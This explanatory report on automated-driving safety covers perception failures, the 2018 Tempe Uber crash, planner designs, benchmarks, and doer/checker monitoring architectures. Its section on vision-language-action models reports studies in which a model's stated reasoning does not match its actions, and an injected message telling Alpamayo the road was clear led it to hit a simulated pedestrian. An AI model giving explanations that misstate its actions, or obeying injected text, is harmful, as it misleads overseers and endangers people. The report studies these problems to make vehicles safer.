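In unsigned comments in the paper, industry leaders call the method a possible candidate for designing automated driving systems and think it could increase public trust. The paper's co-authors include staff of Volkswagen and its software company CARIAD, so this is not an independent endorsement. The share of "human" pixels that were wrong rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, an increase of nearly a quarter, although the industry leaders describe the false positive rate as almost unchanged.

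Their reservations are more convincing. Safety depends on the whole system, and a planner may be able to compensate for a perception error. They also want clearer survey questions and suggest comparing the software's output with what humans see. Chan and colleagues neither recommend nor reject using the survey's costs in real cars.

### Unfamiliar objects and poor visibility

Changing a threshold or the penalty for an error helps only when the network gives the right answer a reasonable score, which it may not do for objects that were not in the training data. *Anomaly segmentation* marks the parts of a scene that belong to no known class. Most methods for it rely on probabilities, uncertainty or confidence scores, according to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets.

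Networks can be confident but wrong about kinds of objects they were never trained on. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025) introduced a lidar dataset of unexpected objects on roads and found that existing models tended to assign them to known classes with high confidence. The danger depends on the class, because a car will still try to avoid a fallen crate labelled "vehicle" but may drive into one labelled "road".

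Published scores for this task can also overstate how well a method works. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) points out that common benchmarks hide detections that would cause false alarms if the software processed the whole image. Some benchmarks, for example, score only the road area, so a method could do well in the test but still make the vehicle brake for odd-looking things beside the road.

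Detectors recognize even familiar objects less reliably in poor visibility. Mahin and colleagues trained five detectors only on clear daytime scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Performance fell most at night, by up to 62.9% of its clear-day value. With a drop of that size, a detector that scored 0.60 on clear days would score about 0.22.

This does not show that a robotaxi misses most pedestrians at night, because a company would include night scenes in its training data, and Mahin and colleagues deliberately left them out. They say that their design isolates the effect of the conditions, but the clear and adverse images came from two datasets with different cameras and streets. A test on clear daytime images from the second dataset would have shown how much of the drop was due to those differences. Their finding that recognition declined most for buses is also uncertain,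 because the fog images contained only 23 buses.

Better training data and additional sensors can both improve object detection in fog. *FogDrive* (2026) used simulated driving scenes with different densities of fog. Mixing the densities during training improved 3D detection without requiring more data. For camera images, training on fog worked better than trying to remove it first. Adding radar to cameras and lidar improved detection at every density, but this result partly follows from the simulation's assumption that fog does not degrade radar at all.

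### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own ADS and an operator in the driver's seat. The woman was crossing from left to right, away from any crosswalk, on a dry road with street lighting. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a detailed timeline of the software's output.

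| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
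| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her early enough for the car to stop. At 5.6 seconds before impact, she was about 107 metres away and the car was travelling at 71 km/h. With the delay and braking force assumed in the earlier stopping example, a car at this speed needs about 38 metres to stop. Without braking, it would cover that distance in just under two seconds, so the software had more than three seconds to work out that she was crossing.

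It failed to do so partly because, whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's previous positions and treated it as new. It then predicted the path mainly from the label. It assumed that an unknown object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would generally follow the lane. Neither assumption fits a person walking across the road. The discarded positions would have shown that she was moving sideways.

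Classifying her as a pedestrian might not have been enough either. Uber's software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians outside crosswalks. It could predict that they would cross only from their measured motion, and only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. The NTSB at one point attributes the failure to classify her to the missing crosswalk, but its fuller explanation suggests that the missing crosswalk affected the prediction of her path. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks.

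At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds it could no longer do so, and recognised an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second without alerting the operator. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During the delay, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over.

When the second was up, the software could brake hard only if this would prevent the collision. If hard braking would only make the impact less severe, the software would instead sound an alert and slow the car gradually. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so reaching the maximum permitted deceleration of 7 metres per second squared took 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left when the software detected the emergency. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit her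 at 63 km/h.

The Volvo's own emergency braking system could have intervened, but it switched off whenever Uber's ADS was driving. Uber and Volvo explained that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

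Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at about 70 km/h, the highest speed at which the system could help pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the situation on a test track with a dummy and a standard XC90. That car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it. The evidence that the disabled system would have helped is therefore fairly strong.

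The operator was the last safeguard. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, and her phone account was streaming a television show throughout. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. In a later test at the site, a police officer could see a colleague dressed like the pedestrian from 194 metres away, so an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and the company rarely checked the videos of its operators.

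The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

The unstable labels presumably came from a learned classifier. The other technical failures came from explicit human choices to discard the motion history, leave out crossing between crosswalks as a possible goal, delay braking, not brake merely to soften an impact, and disable Volvo's system. The AI did fail to recognise a pedestrian, which is how the crash is often described, but these choices account for most of what went wrong. A classifier that alternates between "vehicle" and "bicycle" has still detected something solid, and software that kept the object's motion history could have predicted that the object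 would enter the car's path.

Uber changed all of these rules after the crash. It also simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. But the new software also classified her correctly from 88 metres away, so the simulation does not show whether changing the written rules alone would have prevented the crash.

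## Decision-making

Planning can fail even when perception works. In Tempe, Uber's software detected an obstacle early enough to avoid it, but the car still hit it, largely because of the software's rules for predicting movement and for braking. Engineers also disagree more about how to build planning systems than perception systems.

Suppose a double-parked delivery van blocks a car's lane on a two-way street with one lane in each direction, and an oncoming car is 100 metres away. To pass the van, the car must drive about 30 metres on the wrong side of the road, which takes 3.6 seconds at 30 km/h. The oncoming car, at 50 km/h, covers 50 metres in that time, so the two cars would be 20 metres apart when the passing car gets back into its lane.

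Before an automated vehicle passes a parked van with a car approaching, its software has to predict what both will do. If the oncoming driver slows to 30 km/h to let the vehicle pass, the gap between them after the pass is 40 metres, but if the driver speeds up to 60 km/h, it is 10 metres. The van might also pull away, or its door might open. The software must then choose a manoeuvre, such as passing now, waiting for the oncoming car, or edging out for a better view. Finally, it calculates an exact trajectory, which sets how much room to leave beside the van and how fast to go at each point.

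These decisions depend on each other. The oncoming driver may slow down only because the car has started to pull out, so software that predicts the driver's behaviour before choosing the car's action will miss some gaps that a human driver would take. On a busy street, the car could wait behind the van for a very long time.

### Written rules and a cost function

PDM-Closed is a well-known planner with no learned component. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *Mosaic*, a paper about combining planners. The planner first finds a sequence of lanes to follow, then predicts that every other road user will keep their current speed and direction. It generates 15 candidate trajectories by combining five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three lines: the middle of the lane, one metre to its left and one metre to its right. It simulates how the car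 would follow each candidate, scores the results on compliance with traffic rules, progress and comfort, and picks the best.

An equation called the Intelligent Driver Model sets the acceleration along each line:

*a* = *A* × [1 − (*v* / *v*₀)⁴ − (*g* / *s*)²]

Here *A* is the maximum acceleration, *v* is the speed, *v*₀ is the target speed, *s* is the gap to whatever is ahead, and *g* is the gap the car should keep at this speed. On an empty road, the last term is close to zero and the car accelerates until it reaches the target speed. As it approaches the van, *s* shrinks, the last term grows and the car brakes to a stop.

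Usually, none of PDM-Closed's 15 candidates will get the car past the van. If the van is two metres wide and stands in the middle of the lane, the car needs to move over by about 2.4 metres to clear it by half a metre, and the candidates move over by at most one metre. Engineers could add candidates that move over further, but the planner would then need a way to decide when driving on the wrong side of the road is acceptable.

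A cost function can make that choice. Le Large and colleagues use this one, written here as a score, so that higher is better:

*S* = *K* × *R* × *D* × *G* × (5*P* + 7*T* + 2*C*) / 14

Every quantity lies between 0 and 1. *K* falls if the car would cause a collision, *R* falls if it leaves the road, and *D* is 1, 0.5 or 0 depending on how far it drives against the traffic. *G* penalises candidates that hardly move. *P* stands for progress, *T* for the time until a possible collision and *C* for comfort. Since the safety scores multiply everything else, a zero in any of them rules out a candidate.

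The following example uses the real formula and weights, but the scores are made up. Suppose the opposite lane is empty. One candidate passes the van and scores 1 for everything except *D*, which is 0.5, so its total is 0.5. Another slows down behind the van and scores 0.3 for progress and 1 for everything else, for a total of 0.75. The car therefore waits behind the van although the road is clear. If engineers relax the limit on driving against the traffic so that *D* stays at 1, passing scores 1 in total and the car overtakes. People set this limit by judgement, and anyone with access to the code can find and dispute it.

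### Imitation of human driving

To build a planner by imitation, engineers collect recordings of people driving and train a network to reproduce what the drivers did next. Training works as it does for a pedestrian detector, except that the driver's trajectory replaces the hand-drawn boxes. If drivers in the recordings passed vans when the oncoming car was far away and waited when it was close, the network can learn roughly how large a gap it needs to pass, without engineers specifying it.

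In borderline cases, some recorded drivers passed a van ahead of them and others waited behind it. A network that gives a single answer and minimises its average error may then propose a path halfway between the two, which leads into the van's rear corner. Newer planners avoid this by generating varied trajectories instead of one average. FlowDrive, for example, starts from random noise and has learned to transform it, step by step, into a plausible trajectory. Its training also corrects for the fact that most recorded driving is uneventful.

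A hybrid version of FlowDrive adjusts this process slightly to produce more overtaking and swerving, then chooses among the results in a separate step.

### Reinforcement learning in simulation

In reinforcement learning, the planner learns by trial and error. Engineers build a simulated street and define a reward, which might add points for progress and subtract many for a collision. The planner tries to pass a van, at first almost at random, and the training procedure makes actions that led to higher rewards more likely. Over many attempts, it can learn to edge out a little for a better view, even if this was never thought of by an engineer or done by a recorded driver.

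GIGAFLOW, one such planner, learned entirely in simulation by practising among many other simulated drivers, a method known as self-play. Its training used no driving data from the benchmark on which Le Large and colleagues compare it with other planners. The weakness of self-play is that the other cars behave like copies of the learner, and the copies could settle on a convention about who goes first that human drivers don't share.

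Reinforcement learning still relies on written rules, because people write the reward. They judge how bad each outcome is rather than what the car should do in each situation, which is easier but has less predictable effects.

### End-to-end models and models that give reasons

The planners described so far receive a list of objects from perception. An end-to-end model works directly from the sensor data, so it can use clues such as the van's hazard lights or a courier walking back to the cab. It may never separately predict the oncoming car's movement or make an explicit choice between passing and waiting.

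Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common way to train these models in two phases. The models first learn to imitate good human drivers, which produces natural-feeling behaviour in ordinary traffic. Reinforcement learning then focuses on rare and dangerous situations from the fleet and from simulation. Companies can also learn from the corrections human drivers make to the system, without paying anyone to label every image.

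A newer type of model, the vision-language-action model, generates text about the scene before it produces a trajectory. For the van, the text might state that the car will move left because a stopped vehicle blocks the lane. Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5, which has ten billion parameters, generates roughly one sentence and then a path for the next 6.4 seconds. Developers hope that putting the problem into words will help the model handle unusual situations and let people see why the car acted as it did. Alpamayo's path-generating network also receives information directly from the cameras, so the path need not depend on the text.

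### Arguments for and against learned decisions

The usual argument for learned decisions is that written rules need more and more exceptions. A rule for passing double-parked vans needs one exception for a van that is signalling to pull out and another for a van waiting at the back of a queue for a red light, since passing that one would leave the car stranded on the wrong side of the road. Nebot and Berrio Perez expect end-to-end models to handle this long tail of unusual cases better than written rules do.

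Defenders of rules can reply that a cost function replaces many separate instructions with a few weights that need little tuning. When Le Large and colleagues halved and doubled the two main weights in their cost function, their planner's benchmark score changed by at most 0.33 points out of 100. This is a good answer to the concern about conflicting rules, but it doesn't address missing rules, because the weights only affect which of the planner's candidates is selected and don't help it distinguish a parked van from a queue of traffic.

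A related argument is that human judgement is hard to code. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, researchers in Delft showed 18 experts from academia and industry a car stuck behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. The opposite lane was empty, but solid double yellow lines prohibited crossing into it, and the passenger had an important meeting. How strictly the experts wanted the car to obey the law depended on the context, which a fixed ranking of "obey the law" and "make progress" does not capture.

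Yet the experts could explain their choices of manoeuvre, and the researchers sorted their reasons into 13 categories. Engineers can try to write at least some of these reasons into a planner. A network trained on recordings learns what drivers did, but not necessarily why. It could learn to cross the line when drivers usually do, rather than when it is safe and there is a good reason to.

One argument against learned decisions is that a planner trained to imitate people will copy their common bad habits, such as squeezing past a parked van when an oncoming car is uncomfortably close. Nebot and Berrio Perez, who favour end-to-end models, accept that imitation reproduces human-style biases. They reply that companies can select good driving for the first phase of training and use reinforcement learning in the second to go beyond human performance. That could work, but a reward that gives too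 much weight to progress will teach the car to push in. Nebot and Berrio Perez themselves list reward design and the realism of simulations among the unsolved difficulties.

Another objection to planners trained on recordings of human drivers is that small errors compound. Suppose the planner steers 20 centimetres too far to the left as it pulls out. Few of the recorded drivers were ever in that position, so its next output is likely to be a bit worse, which takes the car further from the recorded situations. A test that compares each output with a human recording would not detect this, because it puts the car back on the human's path every time. Training in simulation is a fairly convincing remedy, because the planner has to continue from its own errors and so learns to recover from them.

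Critics also object that nobody can inspect the reasons for a learned decision. An engineer can find out why PDM-Closed stayed behind the van by reading its 15 scores. Vision-language-action models are supposed to solve this by generating explanations for their decisions, but this only helps if the explanations match how the decisions were actually made.

### Rules and learning on the nuPlan benchmark

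Rule-based planners have done surprisingly well in direct comparisons. In 2023, Dauner, Hallgarten, Geiger and Chitta introduced one called PDM-Closed in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* and tested it on nuPlan, a benchmark that turns recorded real drives into simulations. In nuPlan's closed-loop tests, the planner controls the simulated car and must continue from wherever its earlier decisions took it. Le Large and colleagues report that PDM-Closed had the best closed-loop results at the time but was very poor at predicting what the human driver had actually done, so the two tasks evidently require different skills.

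Learned planners have since caught up. Le Large and colleagues compared planners on 1,118 nuPlan scenarios and on interPlan, a set of 80 harder scenarios that includes crashed cars, construction zones and jaywalking pedestrians. Scores range from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Type | nuPlan, other cars replay their recordings | nuPlan, other cars react | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | Rules | 75.60 | 77.33 | 31.20 |
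| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.84 | 92.12 | 41.23 |
| FlowDrive | Learned | 91.21 | 85.37 | 36.96 |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned by self-play | Not given | 93.8 | Not given |
| Hybrid FlowDrive | Learned, with added selection | 94.81 | 92.96 | 44.05 |
| Mosaic | PDM-Closed and hybrid FlowDrive | 95.56 | 94.18 | 54.10 |

Mosaic is Le Large and colleagues' own system. At every time step, PDM-Closed and hybrid FlowDrive each propose a trajectory. Mosaic discards any that fail a collision check, scores the rest with the cost function above and follows the better one. If both fail the check, the car makes an emergency stop. The two trajectories scored equally in 52.6% of steps, and Mosaic then used FlowDrive's. Otherwise, it chose PDM-Closed's in 28.8% of all steps and FlowDrive's in the remaining 18.6%.

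Le Large and colleagues then removed parts of the system to measure each part's contribution. The stricter shared check accounted for the drop in collisions, and choosing between planners improved the driving. With the same check in place, PDM-Closed alone scored 92.37 on the reactive test and hybrid FlowDrive alone scored 93.37, compared with 94.18 for the pair. The pair scored zero in 17 scenarios, compared with 28 for PDM-Closed and 23 for hybrid FlowDrive. But in four of the 14 scenario types, the pair did worse than the better planner alone because it sometimes switched to the weaker one.

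In ten interPlan scenarios that required overtaking a parked vehicle, PDM-Closed scored 9.19, as one might expect of a planner that moves sideways by a metre at most. Hybrid FlowDrive scored 26.63 and Mosaic 26.85. Learning improved the scores, but they were still poor. Combining the planners added almost nothing because the rule-based one performed so poorly in these scenarios.

In dense traffic, by contrast, PDM-Closed outperformed hybrid FlowDrive, scoring about 61 against about 40, and Mosaic did slightly better than either. With crashed cars in the way, both planners scored zero on their own and Mosaic scored 29.80. Medium traffic, heavy traffic and crashed cars together account for more than nine of the ten points by which Mosaic beat hybrid FlowDrive on interPlan. There were only ten scenarios of each type, so about three successes could produce Mosaic's score for crashed cars.

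Le Large and colleagues conclude that hybrids are currently the most effective planners on nuPlan. But GIGAFLOW, which works without a rule-based planner, scored 93.8 on the reactive test, higher than every hybrid except Mosaic. The advantage of adding rules may therefore be due more to the weaknesses of imitation learning than to those of learning in general.

### What simulation scores leave out

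A recording of the original human driver scores only 80.32 on the reactive nuPlan test and 14.76 on interPlan, because it can't respond when the simulated traffic behaves differently or when a crashed car is added to the scene. The real driver would have steered around the crashed car, so these scores don't show that PDM-Closed drives better than people.

Some planners were also designed with the test's scoring in mind. PDM-Closed was built to do well on nuPlan's closed-loop score, and Mosaic's cost function is inspired by the same score. Driving on real streets has no official formula that sets the penalty for a near miss.

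The simulated traffic is simple too. In the reactive test, other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, so the oncoming driver never flashes the headlights or stops to wave the car past the van. Planners also receive a ready-made list of objects, so the scores are weak evidence of how they would handle errors in their own car's perception.

The 1,118 scenarios contain only about 4.6 hours of driving, divided into 166,806 time steps of a tenth of a second. By the benchmark's count, Mosaic caused 16 collisions in that time, a rate that would be unacceptable on a road. Le Large and colleagues examined the collisions and judged ten to be unavoidable for any planner. Five of these scenarios began in or just before a collision, and five involved phantom or unstable objects in the recordings. They attributed two more to the way nuPlan assigns fault. They were assessing their own system, but if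 they are right, flaws in the benchmark account for most of the collisions. nuPlan is therefore useful for comparing planners, but it gives almost no indication of how often one would crash in traffic.

### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

If a vision-language-action model writes "move left because a van blocks the lane" and the car moves left, the text matches the action, but the model might have moved left whatever it had written. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) distinguishes reasoning that improves the driving from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. The paper compares two versions of Alpamayo, one with extra reinforcement learning, on 200 examples. The extra training often improved the trajectories even where an annotator judged the reasoning to be the same or worse.

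*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), an early attempt to test whether reasoning matters, trained driving models with different kinds of information missing. Removing the written reasoning hardly changed the planning scores, while removing data about the car's own motion and route reduced them sharply. This shows that a model can learn to plan without written reasoning, but not whether a model that writes out its reasoning uses it.

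To find out whether a model's written reasoning affects its trajectory, researchers have to change the text and see whether the trajectory changes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. After each model wrote its reasoning, they altered the text, for example by replacing "left" with "right", and had the model continue from there. Since any change of wording might affect the output, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. For comparison, they also measured how far the trajectory moved when they blanked out the cameras.

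In two of the models, AutoVLA and ORION, changing the meaning of the text moved the trajectory on average only 3% as much as blanking the cameras did. Deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler moved it about 16% as much. These models apparently need some text in the usual place, but its meaning makes little difference. Changing the meaning had a larger effect on Alpamayo 1.5, at 14% to 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras.

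*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber's automated-vehicle lab, found much the same contrast in a driving simulator. A passage of ORION's own reasoning that made it slow down worked just as well with its words shuffled, and repeating the word "depicts" slowed it nearly twice as much. On an empty road, Alpamayo 1.5 slowed down when the researchers told it there was a car ahead, and after 5.9 seconds it had travelled 20 metres less than usual.

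A model's text can also match its actions without causing them:

| Model | Does the trajectory match the text? | Does changing the meaning change the trajectory? |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Left or right matched in 187 of 202 scenes | Only a little |
| ORION | Speed matched for 74% to 100% of the distance, depending on the situation | Hardly at all |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Left or right matched in 71 of 155 scenes | Yes, but much less than blanking the cameras |

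The figures for left and right come from Manalu and colleagues, and the figures for speed come from Nguyen and colleagues. ORION probably scores high because its text and trajectory are based separately on the same images, so they can agree without either influencing the other.

Alpamayo's result of 71 out of 155 is no better than chance, but it may exaggerate the problem because Manalu and colleagues judged direction by which side the trajectory ended on. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) shows that this method can mislead on a bend. In one example, Alpamayo's output described moving left around a rubbish bin, but its path ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's original heading. The road curved right, and the car had moved left relative to the lane, as described.

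Yu and colleagues checked 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's outputs by hand, mostly with one person doing the labelling. A third of the explanations were unreliable, usually because they described something that the images didn't support. Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 came with a trajectory that didn't match them. Explanations of lane changes were reliable in only 16 of 42 cases, compared with 61 of 75 for staying in the lane, so the text is least trustworthy in situations like passing the van. The sample was chosen to cover many kinds of scene, and error rates in everyday driving could be lower.

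A mismatch may still be a useful warning. Seven of the 26 mismatched trajectories were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. Yu and colleagues propose monitors that look for mismatches while the car is moving. *Lost in Fog* (2026) reports a similar pattern after disturbing the sensor data of an earlier Alpamayo model. The trajectory shifted by 21.8 metres on average when the explanation changed and by 4.1 metres when it didn't. This correlation doesn't show that either output affects the other, because a severe disturbance could easily upset both.

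Models that give better explanations don't seem to drive better either. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, asked 13 models which objects in a scene affected the car and what would happen if those objects changed. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with about 46% for guessing, and four models did worse than guessing. The models' scores had no statistically detectable relationship with the accuracy of their trajectories, although 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate one.

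If a car's reasoning were faithful, the car would also act on mistakes in its text. Nguyen and colleagues placed a pedestrian near the kerb in the simulator and gave Alpamayo 1.5 the message that the road was clear and it should accelerate. It hit the pedestrian in all four trials, though it had always stopped without the message. With the pedestrian in the middle of the lane, it did so in three of four trials, and with a stopped car in the lane, the message had no effect. Alpamayo learned from real camera images, so the simulator's artificial images probably weakened its vision and gave the text more influence than it would have on a road. ORION's driving does not depend on its own text, which protects it from this kind of error but also means that an investigator could learn very little from that text after a crash.

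Foutter and colleagues are trying to train models whose stated reasoning more faithfully reflects how they choose a trajectory. They built a second model that scores whether each reasoning step fits the images, the previous step and the trajectory, and they used its scores as a reward. Their measure of faithfulness was 4% higher than with the best existing method. They acknowledge that a model could pass all these checks and still choose its trajectory in some other way.

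## Why a learned system needs a sanity check

A second program can work out whether a trajectory would hit anything, even when nobody can tell why the planner chose it. This is the idea behind a *sanity check*, which tests, while the vehicle is driving, whether an output is physically plausible and safe enough to act on. The component that runs the test is the *checker*.

Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the road 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the planner proposes to hold that speed for another second. The car would cover 13.9 metres in that time and have 11.1 metres left, but it needs 20.7 metres to stop. A checker can do this calculation almost instantly and reject the plan. It can also check the output of the perception system. If a tracked pedestrian appears to have moved ten metres in a tenth of a second, the implied speed is 360 km/h, so the tracker has probably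 mixed up two people.

A checker can be much simpler than the planner because it only has to accept or reject an output, not find a better one.

Engineers often call a checker a monitor, but they also use that word for other things. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) lists monitors for unfamiliar inputs, for suspicious activity inside a neural network, for outputs that break set limits and for the state of the whole system. Testing an output against limits is a sanity check, but detecting an unfamiliar input is not, because the network may still handle that input correctly.

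### Tests, duplicates, second systems and fallbacks

Pre-release testing covers a sample of situations. If a planner brakes for 9,990 of 10,000 simulated pedestrians, engineers learn roughly how often it fails, but the test does not protect a pedestrian when the planner fails to brake on a real street.

A duplicate computer running the same network protects the car if a chip in the first one burns out. But if the network never learned to recognise someone in a wheelchair, both copies will miss that person.

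An independently designed second driving system produces its own trajectory. Comparing it with the first system's trajectory can reveal an error, but not which system made it. The two trajectories may also differ when neither is wrong. For example, one system might wait behind a double-parked van while the other passes it, and both plans could be safe.

A checker only rejects plans, so it also needs a fallback. A car at 50 km/h keeps moving in the meantime.

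Mosaic contains most of these parts. Its two planners are separate designs, its collision check is a sanity check and its emergency stop is the fallback.

### Sha's Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, developed the idea long before neural networks drove cars. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) dealt with industrial computers. Sha (2001) then questioned the common belief that building software in several different ways makes it robust, and proposed "using simplicity to control complexity" instead. The resulting design, Simplex, combines two algorithms to keep the safety of one and gain the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008).

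In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose a company has a fast program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that it has proved correct. It lets the fast program rearrange the list only through a small verified component, which cannot add, delete or change any item. When the fast program finishes, a check runs through the list once to confirm that it is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is always correct and usually fast, whatever the company uses as the fast sorter, including a person.

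A program can quickly check whether a list has been sorted correctly, but Sha notes that it may be impossible to tell whether a command to a moving machine is correct. Simplex therefore tests whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. If recovery might fail, the system rejects the command. Otherwise, it accepts the command without knowing whether it is correct.

In the car 25 metres from the pedestrian, the simple controller might do nothing except brake hard. If the planner submits its plan a tenth of a second at a time, the car travels 1.4 metres in each step at full speed. The checker accepts the first three steps because they leave the car 20.8 metres away, where it can still just stop. It rejects the fourth step, even if the planner was about to swerve into an empty lane.

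Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has two flight controllers. The normal one, developed for the 777, is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. The other uses control laws that Boeing developed for the 747 and had used in service for over 25 years. The complex controller should keep the aircraft within limits where the older one could take over.

The design works only if faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, the simple part runs on time, and it works correctly despite every fault the designers assumed could occur. In a car, this rules out a checker that shares unprotected memory with the planner or waits in a queue behind it.

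An aircraft's instruments measure its speed and attitude fairly directly, but a car's safety depends on other people's movements, which its software has to infer from images and laser echoes. The University of Illinois' *Verifiable Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* criticises driving software for spreading responsibility for avoiding collisions throughout the system. For example, many detectors use one network to determine both whether an object exists and what it is, although a car needs only the first answer to avoid hitting it. *Synergistic Redundancy* (Bansal, Yu and colleagues, including Sha, 2022) similarly describes open-source driving software as a set of complex, interdependent tasks that rely heavily on neural networks.

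### Doer and checker

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has done much to promote a related design for cars. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) propose separating the most complex driving functions from simpler safety functions. They judge that the complex algorithms remain very difficult to certify, but that engineers could apply existing software safety methods to a system divided this way.

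In their slides, Koopman and Wagner call the learned software the "actuator" and its partner the "monitor". This is confusing because an actuator is normally the hardware that moves the steering or brakes. Engineers now more often call the two parts the *doer* and the *checker*. The doer usually works but may sometimes be unsafe. If the checker catches every unsafe output, a mistake by the doer makes the car drive badly or stop, but doesn't endanger anyone. The slides show that the idea had already been used outside laboratories in APD, an unmanned vehicle that had a safety monitor by 2009.

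The most basic version blocks the doer's output. That suits a machine that is safe when it stands still, but a car on a motorway needs steering. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a three-part version in which a selector can approve the doer's commands, reject them or switch to a fallback that seeks a minimal risk condition.

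The design fails if the doer can overrule the checker. Suppose the checker rejects a trajectory because an object is lying in the lane, but then accepts it because the doer classifies the object as a plastic bag. The car's safety now depends on the doer's classification. Similarly, if the checker tests for collisions but not for leaving the road, only the doer keeps the car on the road. Engineers can look for such gaps by imagining that the doer knows the whole design and is trying to cause a crash. If it could succeed, they have to treat the doer as critical to safety too.

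*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes the goal as a "small trusted base", meaning that only a few parts must work for the car to be safe. Even this small base includes the sensor hardware, the low-level control software and the actuators, as well as the monitor that does the checking.

### The argument for a checker

The case for putting a checker around a learned driving system has three premises:

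1. Testing cannot show that a learned system fails rarely enough.
2. Engineers can verify a simpler checker more strongly.
3. The learned system and the checker seldom fail at the same time.

The conclusion that the pair is safer than the learned system alone also depends on the unstated assumption that the fallback does less harm than the outputs the checker rejects, including those it rejects by mistake.

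### How far a car must drive without a death

Suppose a car causes fatal crashes at a constant average rate *r* per mile. The probability that it drives *n* miles without one follows from the standard reliability formula, which also appears in the University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides based on Sha's work:

*P* = e^(−*r* × *n*)

To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *r*, engineers need a distance so long that a car with rate *r* would have only a 5% chance of completing it without a fatal crash. Setting *P* to 0.05 and solving for the distance gives:

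*n* = −ln(0.05) / *r* = 2.996 / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*

Kalra and Paddock used an almost identical formula in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for RAND, an American research organisation. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

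The rate has changed little since then. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, gives 1.19 for 2024. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) estimates 1.10 for 2025, and the department estimates 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026.

| Period | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a death |
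|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1.09 | 275 million |
| 2024 | 1.19 | 252 million |
| 2025 (estimate) | 1.10 | 272 million |
| January to March 2026 (estimate) | 0.99 | 303 million |

The last row is probably lower than the full-year figure will be, since the first quarter of 2025 was also below that year's average. *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, from the non-profit National Safety Council, gives 1.12 for the first six months.

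These are rates of deaths, not of fatal crashes. Driverless Future, a blog, objects that RAND should have counted crashes. The objection is fair, because one crash can kill several people and the formula assumes separate events, but the correction is small. Using 32,166 fatal crashes in a year, the blog calculates a distance of 291 million miles. If a fatal crash kills 1.09 people on average, the 2025 estimate corresponds to about 1.01 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and the distance is 297 million miles.

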